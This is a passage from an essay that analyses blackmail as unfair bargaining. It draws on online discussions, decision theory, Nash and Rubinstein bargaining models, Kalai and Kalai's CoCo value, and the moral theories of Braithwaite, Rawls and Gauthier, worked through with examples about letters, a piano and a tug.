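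Cunningham chooses (10, 100) because that is what happens if the man destroys the letters without asking for anything. This is the default again, but it is now one of several things that can make a division stand out, rather than what defines blackmail. Others can override it, as they do for the drowning child.

Custom can also affect whether a demand is blackmail. In an example from *Semi open thread blackmail*, one member of a couple says, "if you do the dishes I will do the laundry". Laundry is more work, and nobody knows whose turn it is to do which, so this isn't blackmail. But suppose this person customarily does the laundry, and only the dishes are in doubt. According to the participant who gave the example, refusing to do the laundry unless the other person does the dishes would then be blackmail. The division of work is the same in both cases, but the custom changes what each of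 them can fairly expect.

But a focal point isn't always fair. Suppose every shopkeeper in a street has paid a gang £50 a week for twenty years. Everyone expects a new shopkeeper to pay £50, so that sum stands out. If focal points were always fair, a demand for £50 would be reasonable, and the gang would be blackmailing the new shopkeeper only if it asked for more. Cunningham needs a standard of fairness by which the usual payment can be unfair, and his "some sort of Schelling point or something" doesn't provide one.

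### Does a blackmailer create any gains?

Cunningham's table doesn't show a difference that Richard Kennaway pointed out. A seller leaves you the option of keeping things as they are, but a blackmailer takes that option away. Kennaway described the blackmailer's offer as one you can't refuse, unlike the seller's.

In the case of the letters, there is nothing to divide if we measure from before the demand, because paying only moves £60 from her to him. There is £110 to divide only if we measure from the release of the letters, which he threatened in order to get paid. Cunningham may have been uneasy about this, since he put "gains from the trade" in quotation marks when discussing the letters.

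Armstrong replied that a seller can also take away something the buyer had. Once the owner of the MacGuffin has committed to refusing £10 or less, the buyer can no longer get it for £9.50. To Armstrong, this therefore seemed to differ from blackmail only in degree. Kennaway answered that the buyer was still no worse off than if the negotiation had never begun. That is true, but it helps distinguish the two only if people agree on when the negotiation began and what would have happened otherwise.

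Armstrong tested this with an example in which a Countess wants a winged sandal. The Baron who owns it stops it from being donated to charity at the last moment so that he can sell it to her. He is the owner, but he is also the one changing what was going to happen. Kennaway said this wasn't blackmail because the Countess had never owned the sandal. He thought it might be a kind of market manipulation, such as cornering. His answer is sensible, but it depends on who owned the sandal, whereas his original test depended on whether somebody had removed the status quo as an option.

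Armstrong accepted that much of the law exists to settle such starting points, mostly through rules about ownership and contracts. But he doubted that the law's choices follow from any definition that makes sense in itself, citing the difficulty of intellectual property. Kennaway thought that any border looks blurry up close, but that this needn't stop people from drawing it.

Nesov's reply about the landslide also bears on whether the gains are real. Someone who can divert the landslide has something to sell, and it makes sense to measure the gains from a baseline in which the house is lost. If the man with the letters is certain to release them unless she pays, then the £110 is as real as the value of the house. But it doesn't follow that he deserves half of it, because we can expect people, unlike landslides, to deal fairly with one another.

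A case from *Semi open thread blackmail* falls between those of the man and the landslide. Two former lovers would both be embarrassed if their letters got out. One of them has walled up the letters in a cave and now plans to divert a river for unrelated reasons. He knows this will make the entrance crumble and the wind will blow the letters out, and he offers to leave the river alone for money. One participant considered this a perfect example of splitting the gains from trade, but conceded that most people would feel it was extortion.

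Suppose that diverting the river is worth £50 to him, and that publication would cost him £10 and her £100. He would gain £40 by going ahead, so any payment between £40 and £100 leaves both of them better off than if he went ahead. If they split the gain equally, she pays £70, which is more than the £60 the man in the original story demanded. If an equal split is fair here, she has less to complain about even though she pays more, because he is giving up something he wanted.

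### Fair demands and unfair trades

If blackmail is an unfair demand, a fair demand can't be blackmail, however unpleasant the threat behind it. This conflicts with Armstrong's own tree, under which civil rights boycotts can count as extortion even though the protesters were demanding fair treatment. People who dislike calling the boycotts extortion may see this conflict as a point in favour of the reduction. The reduction also avoids the awkward conclusion that the police blackmail a kidnapper by threatening him, since they demand only that he spare someone he had no right to harm.

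Other fair demands are harder for the reduction to explain. Suppose the author owes the man £60, and he threatens to publish her letters unless she pays. The sum is fair, so by the reduction he isn't blackmailing her, though an English court could still convict him. The reduction depends only on what he asks for, not on how he tries to get it. His method can matter to her even though she ought to pay her debts anyway. If she pays only because of the letters, he may learn to use them the next time they disagree about what she owes.

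The reduction also counts some trades as blackmail that most people would describe differently. Suppose the trinket that can save a civilisation is a cure for a plague. If a fair price is half of what the civilisation is worth, an owner who demands 99.9% asks for almost twice that, and the excess is far more than any private blackmailer could demand. Yet he didn't cause the disease, and without him everyone would have died. People might call him a monster or a profiteer, but fewer would call him a blackmailer.

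Ordinary usage isn't entirely against reducing blackmail to unfair bargaining. A participant in the discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* thought it was extortion to sell food to starving families when one ought to give it to them. On this view, extortion is demanding more for something than one should, or demanding anything for what one should provide for free. That is close to Cunningham's proposal, with morality setting the fair point.

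People can also feel cheated by ordinary prices. Another participant mentioned nineteenth-century railway companies that put uncomfortable benches in third-class carriages so that passengers would pay for second class. Some software companies similarly sell restricted programs and remove the restrictions for customers who buy the "professional" version. The participant thought people resent these tactics because they believe that anyone who can make them better off with no effort should do so. But by that rule the man who is moving should give away his piano, since that would save him £10. A sense of unfairness this strong would rule out much useful trade.

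One reply to Armstrong suggests that people condemn blackmail more readily than high prices because it is easier to identify where the wrongdoing begins. A person either commits to publishing letters or doesn't, whereas prices range continuously from reasonable to outrageous. This partly explains people's reactions, but a blackmailer's demands also vary, since the man could ask for anything from an evening's conversation to £99.

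### One policy for both

An agent that treats blackmail as unfair bargaining doesn't have to decide which of the two it faces before answering a demand. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposes a rule that covers both. A rational agent should do worse than the fair outcome only if its opponent does too. If bargaining fails, the agent should do worse than the Nash equilibrium only if its opponent also does worse. An agent that accepts less than its fair share while its opponent gets more is *exploitable*, because others can profit by making it unfair demands.

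Suppose the fair outcome in the letters case is that the man stays silent and the author pays nothing. If she pays £60, she is £60 below the fair outcome and he is £60 above it, so the rule forbids her to pay. If she refuses and he releases the letters, she is £100 below the fair outcome, but he is £10 below it, so he has gained nothing by his demand. Yudkowsky notes that the rule excludes giving in to blackmail. The rule also forbids the neighbour to pay £60 for the piano if its fair price is £45, since she would be £15 below the fair outcome and the seller £15 above it. Both women can apply the rule without deciding whether the demand is blackmail.

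An agent can also use a fair point to decide when to stop standing firm. If the buyer and the seller of the piano both insist on a fair share and agree that £45 is fair, the sale goes through. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* derives both refusing blackmail and sometimes refusing $4 out of $10 from the same decision theory. On this view, an agent known for doing both has a reputation for acting rationally, and doesn't need a separate excuse for each apparently irrational refusal.

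Yudkowsky used the cure to show that the buyers can exploit the owner too. Suppose a fair price would be half of what the civilisation is worth, and the owner would lose almost nothing by parting with the cure. The buyers commit to paying no more than 10%, and prove to the owner that they can't change their minds. If the owner is a causal decision theorist, he will sell for 10%, because he would otherwise get nothing. He doesn't consider that the buyers made the commitment only because he was the sort of person who would accept it. Yudkowsky thought that if half was the fair division, it was probably rational for each side to refuse a share noticeably below half.

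Unfair bargaining resembles blackmail, because in both cases someone can exploit a causal decision theorist by committing first. But Yudkowsky said only that the two problems "may or may not" turn out to be the same in a completed theory. Armstrong replied that he had never seen a theory that clearly separated dividing gains from everything else. When two agents meet, each may have built, or decided not to build, things that could help or harm the other. Someone has to decide which of these count towards the gains before the gains can be divided.

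There are reasons to treat blackmail and unfair bargaining as separate problems. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes a later comment by Yudkowsky that a rational agent should generally do at least as well as a rock. If the man with the letters acts only in the hope of payment, the letter writer can get her fair share by ignoring him, as a rock would, but someone who wants the MacGuffin can't get a fair share that way. The letter writer therefore needs to know only that she should pay nothing for his silence, while the buyer has to work out a fair price.

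Blackmail and bargaining also affect later dealings differently. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats extortion and bargaining as similar only within a single encounter between two people. A threat shows that the person making it is willing to be very uncooperative, which can discourage others from cooperating with him and rule out future trade with the victim. Silas Barta, another participant in the discussion with Armstrong, made later dealings part of the reduction. In his view, people call something blackmail when they sense that it will move the focal point against them in later dealings, which they don't usually sense about a trade.

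All of this depends on knowing which outcome is fair. Yudkowsky called the fair outcome in the rule "magical" because the rule assumes that somebody has already found it. He hoped that knowing how an agent should use a fair outcome would help to show what the outcome should be. Until somebody finds it, the rule can't settle whether the author should pay if the man lowers his demand to £45. She should refuse if the fair outcome is free silence, but pay if it is an equal split of the £110.

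## How does bargaining theory reward a stronger party?

*Bargaining theory* is the part of game theory concerned with how people divide gains. Even when two parties split the gains from trade equally, the one with the better fallback ends up with more, because each party's share comes on top of what it would get if the talks failed. Bargaining theorists calculate the size of this advantage, as well as the advantages of patience, readiness to take risks and the power to harm the other side.

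### Better alternatives

The theory's founding paper is *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), by the mathematician John Nash. He wrote it as an undergraduate for a course in international economics, before he knew that game theory existed, according to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). Nash asked how much each of two people should expect to gain from a chance to bargain. He assumed that they were highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully aware of each other's preferences.

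Nash wanted a rule that would pick one outcome in every such case, and he imposed four conditions, or *axioms*, on it. Rescaling either person's utility must not change the outcome. The outcome must lie on the Pareto frontier. If swapping the two people leaves the set of possibilities unchanged, both must gain equally. If they would choose an outcome from a set of possibilities, they must still choose it when some of the other possibilities disappear.

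Only one rule, the *Nash bargaining solution*, meets all four conditions. It selects the agreement that gives the largest product when the two people's gains are multiplied together. Each person's gain is how much more utility they get from the agreement than from the disagreement point.

To prove this, Nash rescaled the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No possible outcome then has gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between such an outcome and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the possible outcomes therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the two people and contains no total above 2. If every outcome in the square were possible, (1, 1) would be the solution under the second and third conditions. By the fourth condition, removing the outcomes that aren't possible does not change the solution.

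In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have no money and swap goods. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utility scales Nash chose for them, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill also gave Jack a box, they would gain 8 and 6, for a product of 48. Nash's rule picks the swap with the largest product, so it picks the first. Multiplying all of Jack's figures by ten would multiply every product by ten and leave that choice unchanged, so the rule doesn't require comparing Bill's utility with Jack's.

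Suppose two people can share £100 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. If the first gets £*x*, the product of their gains is *x* × (100 − *x*), which is largest when each gets £50. Now suppose the first person would have £40 even if the talks failed. The product becomes (*x* − 40) × (100 − *x*), which is largest when she gets £70 and the other person gets £30. Each then gains £30 by agreeing.

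If an extra pound matters equally to both parties, and they can pay each other, each gets their fallback plus half of the gains from trade. Let *T* be the largest total they can reach together, and let *a* and *b* be what the first and second parties would get without a deal. The first party's share is:

*a* + (*T* − *a* − *b*) / 2 = (*T* + *a* − *b*) / 2

In the piano case, *T* is £100, the seller's fallback is −£10 and the buyer's is £0, so the price is £45. If a dealer would pay £30 for the piano, the seller's fallback rises by £40 and the price rises by £20, to £65.

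The formula depends on the difference between the two fallbacks. Adding a pound to your own fallback gains you 50p, and so does taking a pound off the other party's. This gives a bargainer a reason to worsen the other party's fallback. But Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The piano sale meets this condition, but the case of the letters doesn't.

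### Patience

Nash's axioms describe a good outcome without describing how the parties reach it. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) modelled the talks. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. A player who rejects a proposal can make the next one, but both would rather have their share sooner. Each has a *discount factor*, which measures patience. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 values a pound in the next round as much as 90p now.

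The first proposer has to offer the other player just enough to stop her waiting for her own turn. Let *x* be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing and *y* the share that player 2 keeps when proposing, and let their discount factors be *d*₁ and *d*₂. Player 2 will accept *d*₂ × *y* now, because that is what getting *y* in the next round is worth to her. Player 1 therefore offers her exactly that, so 1 − *x* = *d*₂*y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = *d*₁*x*. Solving the two equations gives player 1's share:

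*x* = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂)

If the first proposer has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other player has one of 0.8, the first proposer gets 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%. The less patient player could reject this offer and get about 36% by proposing next, but that is worth only 29% to her now, so she accepts 29%. If she goes first instead, she gets 36% and the more patient player gets 64%, so going first helps her but doesn't make up for her impatience. If both had a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer would get about 53%, and the advantage of going first shrinks towards zero as both become more patient.

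Both players can foresee how the talks would go, so they agree in the first round, and the patient player profits from being able to wait without having to do so. Rubinstein's result uses *perfect* equilibria, in which nobody relies on a threat they wouldn't want to carry out when the time came. A player who rejects a poor offer expects to do better by proposing next, but a blackmailer has no such reason to release the letters if the victim refuses to pay.

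If each round of talks costs both sides a fixed sum, a small difference in those costs can decide almost the whole split. Suppose two people are dividing £100, and each round of delay costs the first proposer £1 and the other person £2. The first proposer gets the whole £100, but would get only £1 if the costs were swapped. The talks have no last round, so the person who loses less in each round can always outlast the other.

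Rubinstein's model has a single equilibrium partly because nothing else happens during the talks. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the players also play a second game until they agree, and their income during the talks depends on it. For example, a union might choose each week whether to strike. If the players are patient enough, there can be many equilibria. In some, the players delay agreement even though they are fully rational and have perfect information.

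### Less fear of risk

Nash's rule divides utility, which doesn't always rise in proportion to money. People who dislike risk get less utility from each extra pound than from the one before. Suppose a woman's utility is the square root of her money. She would be as happy with £25 for certain as with an even chance of £100 or nothing. If she is dividing £100 with a man to whom every pound matters equally, her share under Nash's rule is the *x* that makes √*x* × (100 − *x*) as large as possible. This gives her £33.33 and leaves him £66.67.

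Caution costs her money. Suppose they are about to settle on £50 each. He would accept a risk of almost 2% that the talks collapse to gain one more pound. She would give up a pound rather than run a risk of much more than 1%. So if he insists on another pound, she has more reason to give way than he does. Her share falls until both would accept about the same risk over the next pound. This happens when she has £33.33, and the risk is then about 1.5%.

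Caution can help a bargainer if the deal itself is a gamble that could leave her worse off than no deal, because the other party may have to offer her better terms before she accepts.

### The power to harm

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cases in which threats matter. Until then, the disagreement point had been a fact about the situation, such as the cost of carting away a piano. In the new model, each party first picks a threat, which is what they will do if the talks fail. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the parties divide the gains from there by Nash's earlier rule. Both know this, so each picks the threat that will lead to their best final share.

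Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), an early version of the article, gives two ways to reach the solution. One starts from axioms, and the other treats the negotiation as a game in which the players choose their moves separately.

If the parties can pay each other, the formula for sharing money shows what each should threaten. The first party's share is (*T* + *a* − *b*) / 2. The threats don't affect *T*, because it is the most that the two could get by working together. The first party should therefore choose the threat that makes *a* − *b* as large as possible, and the second party should choose the one that makes it as small as possible. This is a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Such a game has a single *value*, the result when both play as well as they can. If that value is *v*, the final shares are:

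First party: *T* / 2 + *v* / 2

Second party: *T* / 2 − *v* / 2

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call these shares the *cooperative-competitive value*, or CoCo value. They split the payoffs of every outcome into two parts. The first is the average of the two players' payoffs, which both players want to be high. The second is how far each player's payoff is above or below that average, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's CoCo value is the highest possible average plus the value to that player of the contest over the second part.

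In one example, two hot-dog vendors must each choose between an airport with 40 customers a day and a beach with 100. Vendor 1 makes $1 on each hot dog and Vendor 2 makes $2. If both choose the same place, they share its customers.

| | Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Total | Vendor 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to the airport | 20 | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Vendor 1 goes to the airport, Vendor 2 to the beach | 40 | 200 | 240 | −160 |
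| Vendor 1 goes to the beach, Vendor 2 to the airport | 100 | 80 | 180 | 20 |
| Both go to the beach | 50 | 100 | 150 | −50 |

The two vendors can earn at most $240 a day between them. If each tries to maximize its lead over the other, both go to the beach, and Vendor 1 earns $50 less than Vendor 2. Vendor 1's share is therefore half of $240 minus half of $50, or $95, and Vendor 2's is $145. To reach this split, Vendor 2 takes the beach and pays Vendor 1 $55 a day to stay at the airport. Neither vendor's threat is especially nasty, because each would go to the beach anyway if they couldn't make a deal.

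Knowledge can also make a party stronger. Suppose the beach has 200 customers on sunny days and none on cloudy days, both are equally likely, and only Vendor 1 can predict the weather. The average demand is the same as before, but Vendor 1's forecasts would raise the vendors' largest average total from $240 to $260. Under the CoCo rule, Vendor 1 gets $115 and Vendor 2 still gets $145, so Vendor 1 receives the whole benefit of the forecasts.

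The rule relies on the vendors being able to pay each other. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes a version with different profits, in which the vendors can make $680 a day between them but would make only $400 if each did what was best for themselves. If they can't exchange money, Nash's rule has them toss a coin for the beach, which gives them $420 and $140 on average. If they can, the CoCo value gives them $440 and $240. Other theorists had proposed rules that differ from Nash's when the parties can't pay each other. Kalai and Kalai point out in the published version of *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013) that all the major solutions of this kind agree when the parties can.

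### The price of the letters

If the talks fail, the man with the letters can either release them or keep quiet. The woman who wrote them has no way to hurt him. Releasing them would cost him £10 and her £100, leaving him £90 ahead of her, while keeping quiet would leave them level. He therefore threatens to release them, and the value of the contest is £90 to him. The largest total they can reach together is £0, which they get if he keeps quiet. His CoCo value is half of £0 plus half of £90, so she pays him £45.

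This £45 is his *threat advantage*, the extra share a party gets because it can hurt the other more than it hurts itself. If the other side can't retaliate, the threat advantage is half the difference between the harm and what inflicting it would cost the threatener. Alice, who can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500, has a threat advantage of $4,750, far more than the $1,000 she asked for. If releasing the letters would cost the man more than £100, he would have no threat advantage.

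The author would pay less if she could retaliate. Suppose she could spend £5 to do the blackmailer £40 worth of damage. If both carried out their threats, he would lose £50 and she would lose £105. Her loss would exceed his by only £55, so his price would fall to half of that, £27.50. She would save £17.50 without carrying out her threat.

The man gets £45 only if he can bind himself to a threat that he wouldn't want to carry out. In the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, the economist John Harsanyi explained that Nash's cooperative games allow players to make irrevocable threats as well as enforceable agreements. If the man couldn't make his threat irrevocable, the disagreement point would be £0 for both, and the author would pay nothing. Nash's model lets both sides commit to threats, but it doesn't let one side make a final demand before the other can.

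### Harms that nobody uses

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by a writer using the name Diffractor, describes how the CoCo rule rewards someone who acquires a new way to do harm. Suppose you discover an option that costs you nothing and that your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid. Using it would put you $1,000 further ahead of your opponent, so the rule raises your share by $500. Diffractor calls this a "please don't hurt me" payment.

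You never use the option, because you and your opponent agree and reach the largest total. The contest over who can get further ahead is hypothetical and only determines how much one of you should pay the other. A new weapon therefore brings in money without doing any damage. If it cost $300 to develop, you would still profit by $200. Your opponent has the same incentive, and if she develops an equally harmful weapon, the two threats cancel out and each of you is $300 poorer than if neither had developed one.

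This incentive follows from one of the axioms behind the rule. Kalai and Kalai prove that only the CoCo value meets six conditions:

- The parties reach the largest possible total.
- Adding a fixed sum to all of a player's payoffs adds the same sum to that player's value.
- A player who would come out ahead whatever the two of them did gets at least as much as the other.
- Losing a possible action never helps a player.
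- Removing an action that only duplicates a mixture of others changes nothing.
- Losing information never helps a player.

The fourth condition is that a player who gains an action can't end up with less. In their shorter paper, Kalai and Kalai say it is natural for an arbitrator to reward players for revealing more options, or at least not to punish them, because this helps the parties reach the largest total. That is a good reason when the new option is somewhere else to sell hot dogs, but a much weaker one when it is a way to hurt somebody, since the largest total stays the same.

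### What the theories claim

These theories take the parties' strength as given and leave open whether a party ought to profit from a particular advantage. In his 1950 paper, Nash sets out to find what each person "should expect to get", and he also calls the solution a fair bargain. Kalai and Kalai write mainly for an arbitrator who wants an efficient and fair result, and say that they aren't trying to describe how people behave. For them, a fair result takes account of what each side could have done to the other.

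The theories often predict that strong parties will get more than they do. In *Bargaining Structure, Fairness, and Efficiency* (1997), Rabin notes that a Proposer in the Ultimatum Game could in theory keep almost everything, but offers in experiments average about 40% of the money. Bargainers also don't always reach the outcome with the largest total payoff. Rabin imagines a "sabotage game" in which a powerful party can propose either splitting $20 equally or keeping $18 of it. The weaker party can't reject the proposal, but can pay 10 cents to destroy $3 of the stronger party's money.

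Many people would take this revenge on someone who kept $18. A Proposer who cared only about money would still make the unfair proposal, because $15 after the sabotage is better than $10 without it. The weaker party would end up with $1.90, and $3.10 of the original $20 would be lost. Rabin didn't run this experiment, but the example shows how great strength can lead to waste if people resent its use. In the CoCo calculation nobody acts on resentment, so the parties always agree.

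The theories don't treat threats as a separate kind of move. Nash explained in 1953 that his model keeps only the information needed for the solution. It treats the parties' possible actions as abstract "strategies", described only by how much each person likes or dislikes the results. Releasing private letters and taking a piano to the tip are therefore both just strategies someone might follow if the talks fail.

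By the CoCo rule, the price of the piano is £45, the same as the price of silence. Kalai and Kalai's second condition guarantees this, because adding £100 to all of the author's payoffs makes them the same as the buyer's. Her value then rises from −£45 to £55, which is what the buyer gains from the sale.

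## Which advantages make a bargain with a stronger party unfair?

Bargaining theory gives the same price, £45, for the blackmailer's silence and for the piano. Anyone who thinks only the blackmail payment is unfair has to explain which advantages a stronger party may use. Three cases help test the answers. In the first, the seller of the piano has a better alternative, because a dealer has offered him £30. In the second, the blackmailer can do harm with the letters he holds. In the third, a storm is driving a ship worth £10,000 to its owner onto the rocks, and only one tug is close enough to tow it clear, which would cost the tug's captain £100.

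| | Piano seller with a dealer's offer | Holder of the letters | Captain of the only tug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least he could take and be no worse off than if the talks fail | £30 | −£10 | £100 |
| Most the other party could pay and be no worse off than if the talks fail | £100 | £100 | £10,000 |
| Price halfway between | £65 | £45 | £5,050 |

If an extra pound matters equally to everyone, Nash's rule picks the halfway price each time.

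### Two musicians

The first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to ethics thought that a fair settlement could reflect this kind of strength. Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, set out to arbitrate between two neighbours, a classical pianist called Luke and a jazz trumpeter called Matthew, who disturb each other when they play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their utilities for each kind of evening. Multiplied by 18 to make whole numbers, they are:

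| | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 18 | 4 |
| Only Matthew plays | 9 | 18 |
| Neither plays | 3 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 2 |

If they can't agree on a timetable, both will play. This is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew slightly prefers it to silence. Matthew therefore has less to fear if the talks fail, so he can hold out for more evenings.

Braithwaite's method resembles the calculation of the CoCo value. Suppes (1958) explains in his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* that it finds the best outcome for both men that keeps the lead one of them would have if each tried to get ahead of the other. Measuring that lead requires a common unit for the two men's utilities, which Braithwaite derived from the geometry of a parabola. Suppes admired the attempt but doubted that geometry would do much to persuade two quarrelling neighbours.

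Braithwaite gave Matthew 26 evenings out of every 43 and Luke 17. Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the two men's gains, gives Luke only one evening in 14 if bargaining starts from both men playing at once. Luke quite likes listening to Matthew, so he gains a lot when the noise stops, even if he never plays the piano.

In *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting Profitable but Insulting Offers*, Athanasiou, London and Zollman place Braithwaite and Nash in a tradition that the philosopher Brian Barry called "justice as mutual advantage". In this tradition, what people owe one another depends on how much they can help or hinder one another. One attraction of the approach is that it gives both sides a reason to keep the agreement. Matthew would have no reason to put down his trumpet if an arbitrator gave him less than he could get by playing it.

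John Rawls objected to Braithwaite's result in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined Matthew as a drummer who doesn't care whether anyone else is playing, and Luke as a violinist who plays sonatas. Braithwaite's method would then make it fair for Matthew to drum whenever he liked. Rawls concluded that dividing benefits according to each person's threat advantage is not a conception of justice. Matthew's preference for noise over silence gives him power over Luke, but it's hard to see why that preference should entitle him to more evenings.

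Rawls wanted people to choose principles of justice behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own talents or place in society. Nobody could then hold out for principles that suited their own strengths. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later statement of the same view, that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Rawls's examples include political power, wealth and native endowment.

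This seems to rule out the strengths of all three men, but Rawls was choosing the basic rules of a society, not the price of a piano. *Right constraints* (Lehning, 1990) points out that Rawls let people keep whatever they became entitled to under fair rules, and let talented people earn more if the arrangement also worked for the good of the least fortunate. So the seller may be entitled to his £65 if a society that allows such prices is better for its poorest members than one that doesn't. People choosing the rules would have little reason to allow the sale of silence, which mostly moves money around and encourages people to look for letters. Rawls's approach can therefore distinguish the cases, but only by comparing whole systems of rules, which is hard for someone who has just received a demand.

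### What each would have had without the other

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier keeps the idea that people bargain with full knowledge of their strengths, but changes where the bargaining starts. John Harsanyi had started from the threats each side would make, and the economist James Buchanan from what would happen if everyone did the best they could for themselves. Gauthier rejects both starting points, arguing that they let people profit from the harm they do to others.

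His remedy is a rule he calls the *proviso*, adapted from John Locke by way of Nozick. It forbids people to improve their own situation through dealings that worsen someone else's. As Lehning explains, whether you have worsened my situation depends on what I could have expected in your absence. You don't have to improve on that, but you may leave me worse off only if you would otherwise be made worse off yourself.

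The proviso removes the blackmailer's advantage. If he didn't exist, the letters would stay private, so publishing them would worsen their author's situation and can't be the starting point for bargaining. If bargaining starts instead from his keeping quiet for free, there are no gains to divide and she owes him nothing. The proviso doesn't weaken the seller or the captain. Without the seller, his neighbour would have no piano, and without the captain, the ship would be lost. By Gauthier's standard, each man is only refusing to make someone better off, so each may still bargain from what would happen if the talks failed.

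Gauthier (1979), in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, then divides the gains by *minimax relative concession*. The least each person could accept is what they would get with no agreement. The most they could hope for is the best outcome for them that leaves the others no worse off than with no agreement. A person's concession is the fraction of the range between these two that they give up. The right agreement is the one in which the largest concession is as small as possible.

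For the piano, the seller's range runs from £30 to £100, and the buyer's runs from £100 to £30. If each gives up half, the price is £65, as under Nash's rule. Nash's and Gauthier's rules can disagree when people can't pay each other. If the starting point is both men playing, Gauthier's rule gives Luke four evenings in 11. Luke then gets about 12.3 out of a possible 18, and Matthew gets about 12.9 on a range from 2 to 18, so each gives up 32% of his range.

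Gauthier's 1979 argument for the rule begins from the fact that no agreement is possible unless somebody makes a concession at least as large as the largest one the rule requires. If making that concession were irrational for one person, it would be irrational for everyone, since all are equally rational. Conceding more would be irrational because nobody has to. He also thought the result was fair, because one person profits at another's expense only if the other has to accept a smaller fraction of the possible gain than anyone needs to accept.

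The same essay shows why a fair way of dividing gains isn't enough. Gauthier imagines a planet with two islands. The Purple People have built a just and prosperous society, while the Green People have squandered their resources and are close to collapse. The Purples discover the Greens and realise they could wipe them out and take their land without risking serious retaliation. One party of Purples, whom Gauthier calls Hobbists, argues that the Purples will do this if there is no agreement. If so, the Greens have nothing to offer, and the Purples have no reason to bargain.

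Gauthier thought that the Hobbists were wrong, but admitted that he had no answer to them without something like the proviso. In 1979 he hadn't shown that a rational person must accept the proviso, but by 1986 he thought he had a reason. He argued that cooperation tends to be unstable if people enter it from positions they gained by making others worse off, because the losing party will reopen the deal when the balance of power shifts. This gives the Purples good reason to restrain themselves if the Greens may one day be strong, but little reason if the Greens will always be weak.

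### Talent and property

The proviso allows great inequality. According to Lehning, Gauthier's reason is that people could use their own powers if they were alone, but not anyone else's. A surgeon who works only for high fees is withholding something her patients wouldn't have without her. Gauthier also thought people could acquire exclusive rights to land and goods, because secure ownership can benefit everyone by letting them specialise and trade. Under the proviso, people can bring all these powers and property to a bargain without having to share them first.

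According to Gauthier, he and Rawls each thought that the other's theory let some people take advantage of others. He complained that Rawls's principles required talented people to use their abilities mainly to raise the position of the worst off. On his reading of Rawls, a talented person who works only for herself robs others of what is rightfully theirs. Lehning thinks this misreads Rawls, who wanted both the talented and the untalented to gain. A surgeon's skill is worth little without hospitals, nurses and people who grow her food, so it is hard to say what part of her income she would have had without them.

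Lehning has two further objections. First, Gauthier calls his theory "morals by agreement", but nobody agrees to the starting point. People come to the bargain with talents and rights that the theory has already assigned them, and these determine most of what follows. Second, Gauthier has an ideally rational representative bargain for each person, so that nobody profits from being a better negotiator. Lehning finds this ad hoc, since bargaining skill is a mental ability like any other. If it's unfair for a good haggler to get more for a piano, Gauthier needs to explain why a skilled surgeon can fairly charge more for an operation.

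The proviso also gives Luke surprisingly little help. If either musician lived alone, he could play every evening, so each worsens the other's situation by playing. But if Matthew stopped playing for Luke's sake, he would be worse off than if Luke didn't exist. The proviso makes an exception for people avoiding such a loss, so it seems to allow both men to play, which leaves Matthew with his original advantage. The proviso works best when only one side does harm, as in the case of the letters.

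### How people get their strength and how they use it

Another answer is that strength itself is never unfair, though a party can get it or use it unfairly. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick held that when other people's actions limit someone's options, whether that person still acts voluntarily depends on whether the others had a right to act as they did. On this view, the seller may use the dealer's offer because he did nothing wrong to get it and would do nothing wrong by accepting it. A rich buyer who can wait a year for a lower price is in the same position.

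On this view, the tug captain may name his price if he happened to be nearby, but he isn't entitled to profit from being the only one left if he sabotaged the other tugs that morning. His job also matters. In *Just Bargains*, a paper on when bad circumstances make consent invalid, Jeffrey Gauthier cites Wertheimer's example of a lifeguard who demands a large payment for a rescue. A captain employed by the coastguard would be in the same position, because rescue would already be part of his job.

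The blackmailer may have got the letters honestly, so any unfairness must lie in how he uses them. Anyone who holds this view therefore needs a theory of which uses are wrong, such as Berman's theory of the blackmailer's motives or Gauthier's proviso.

It can also be hard to say whether someone got their strength unfairly. Zimmerman objected to employers who keep workers from a feasible alternative they would prefer, like the one who stopped the islanders from building boats. The legal scholar Lawrence Alexander replied that employers could always give their capital to the workers. That is feasible, the workers would prefer it, and the employers prevent it by keeping what they own, so every job offer would be coercive by Zimmerman's test. To avoid this, Zimmerman would need to explain how stopping people from building boats differs from keeping one's own factory, and that seems to require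 a view about who is entitled to the factory.

### The competitive price

Under all the answers so far, the captain may ask for £5,050 if he has done nothing to cause the emergency and has no special duty to help. Many people would say that he is exploiting the shipowner. Wertheimer tried to explain why in *Exploitation* (1996). He proposed that a deal can benefit both sides and still be unfair if its price departs from what a hypothetical competitive market would set. Such a market has many buyers and sellers who know what they are doing, so no seller can charge a customer more for being desperate.

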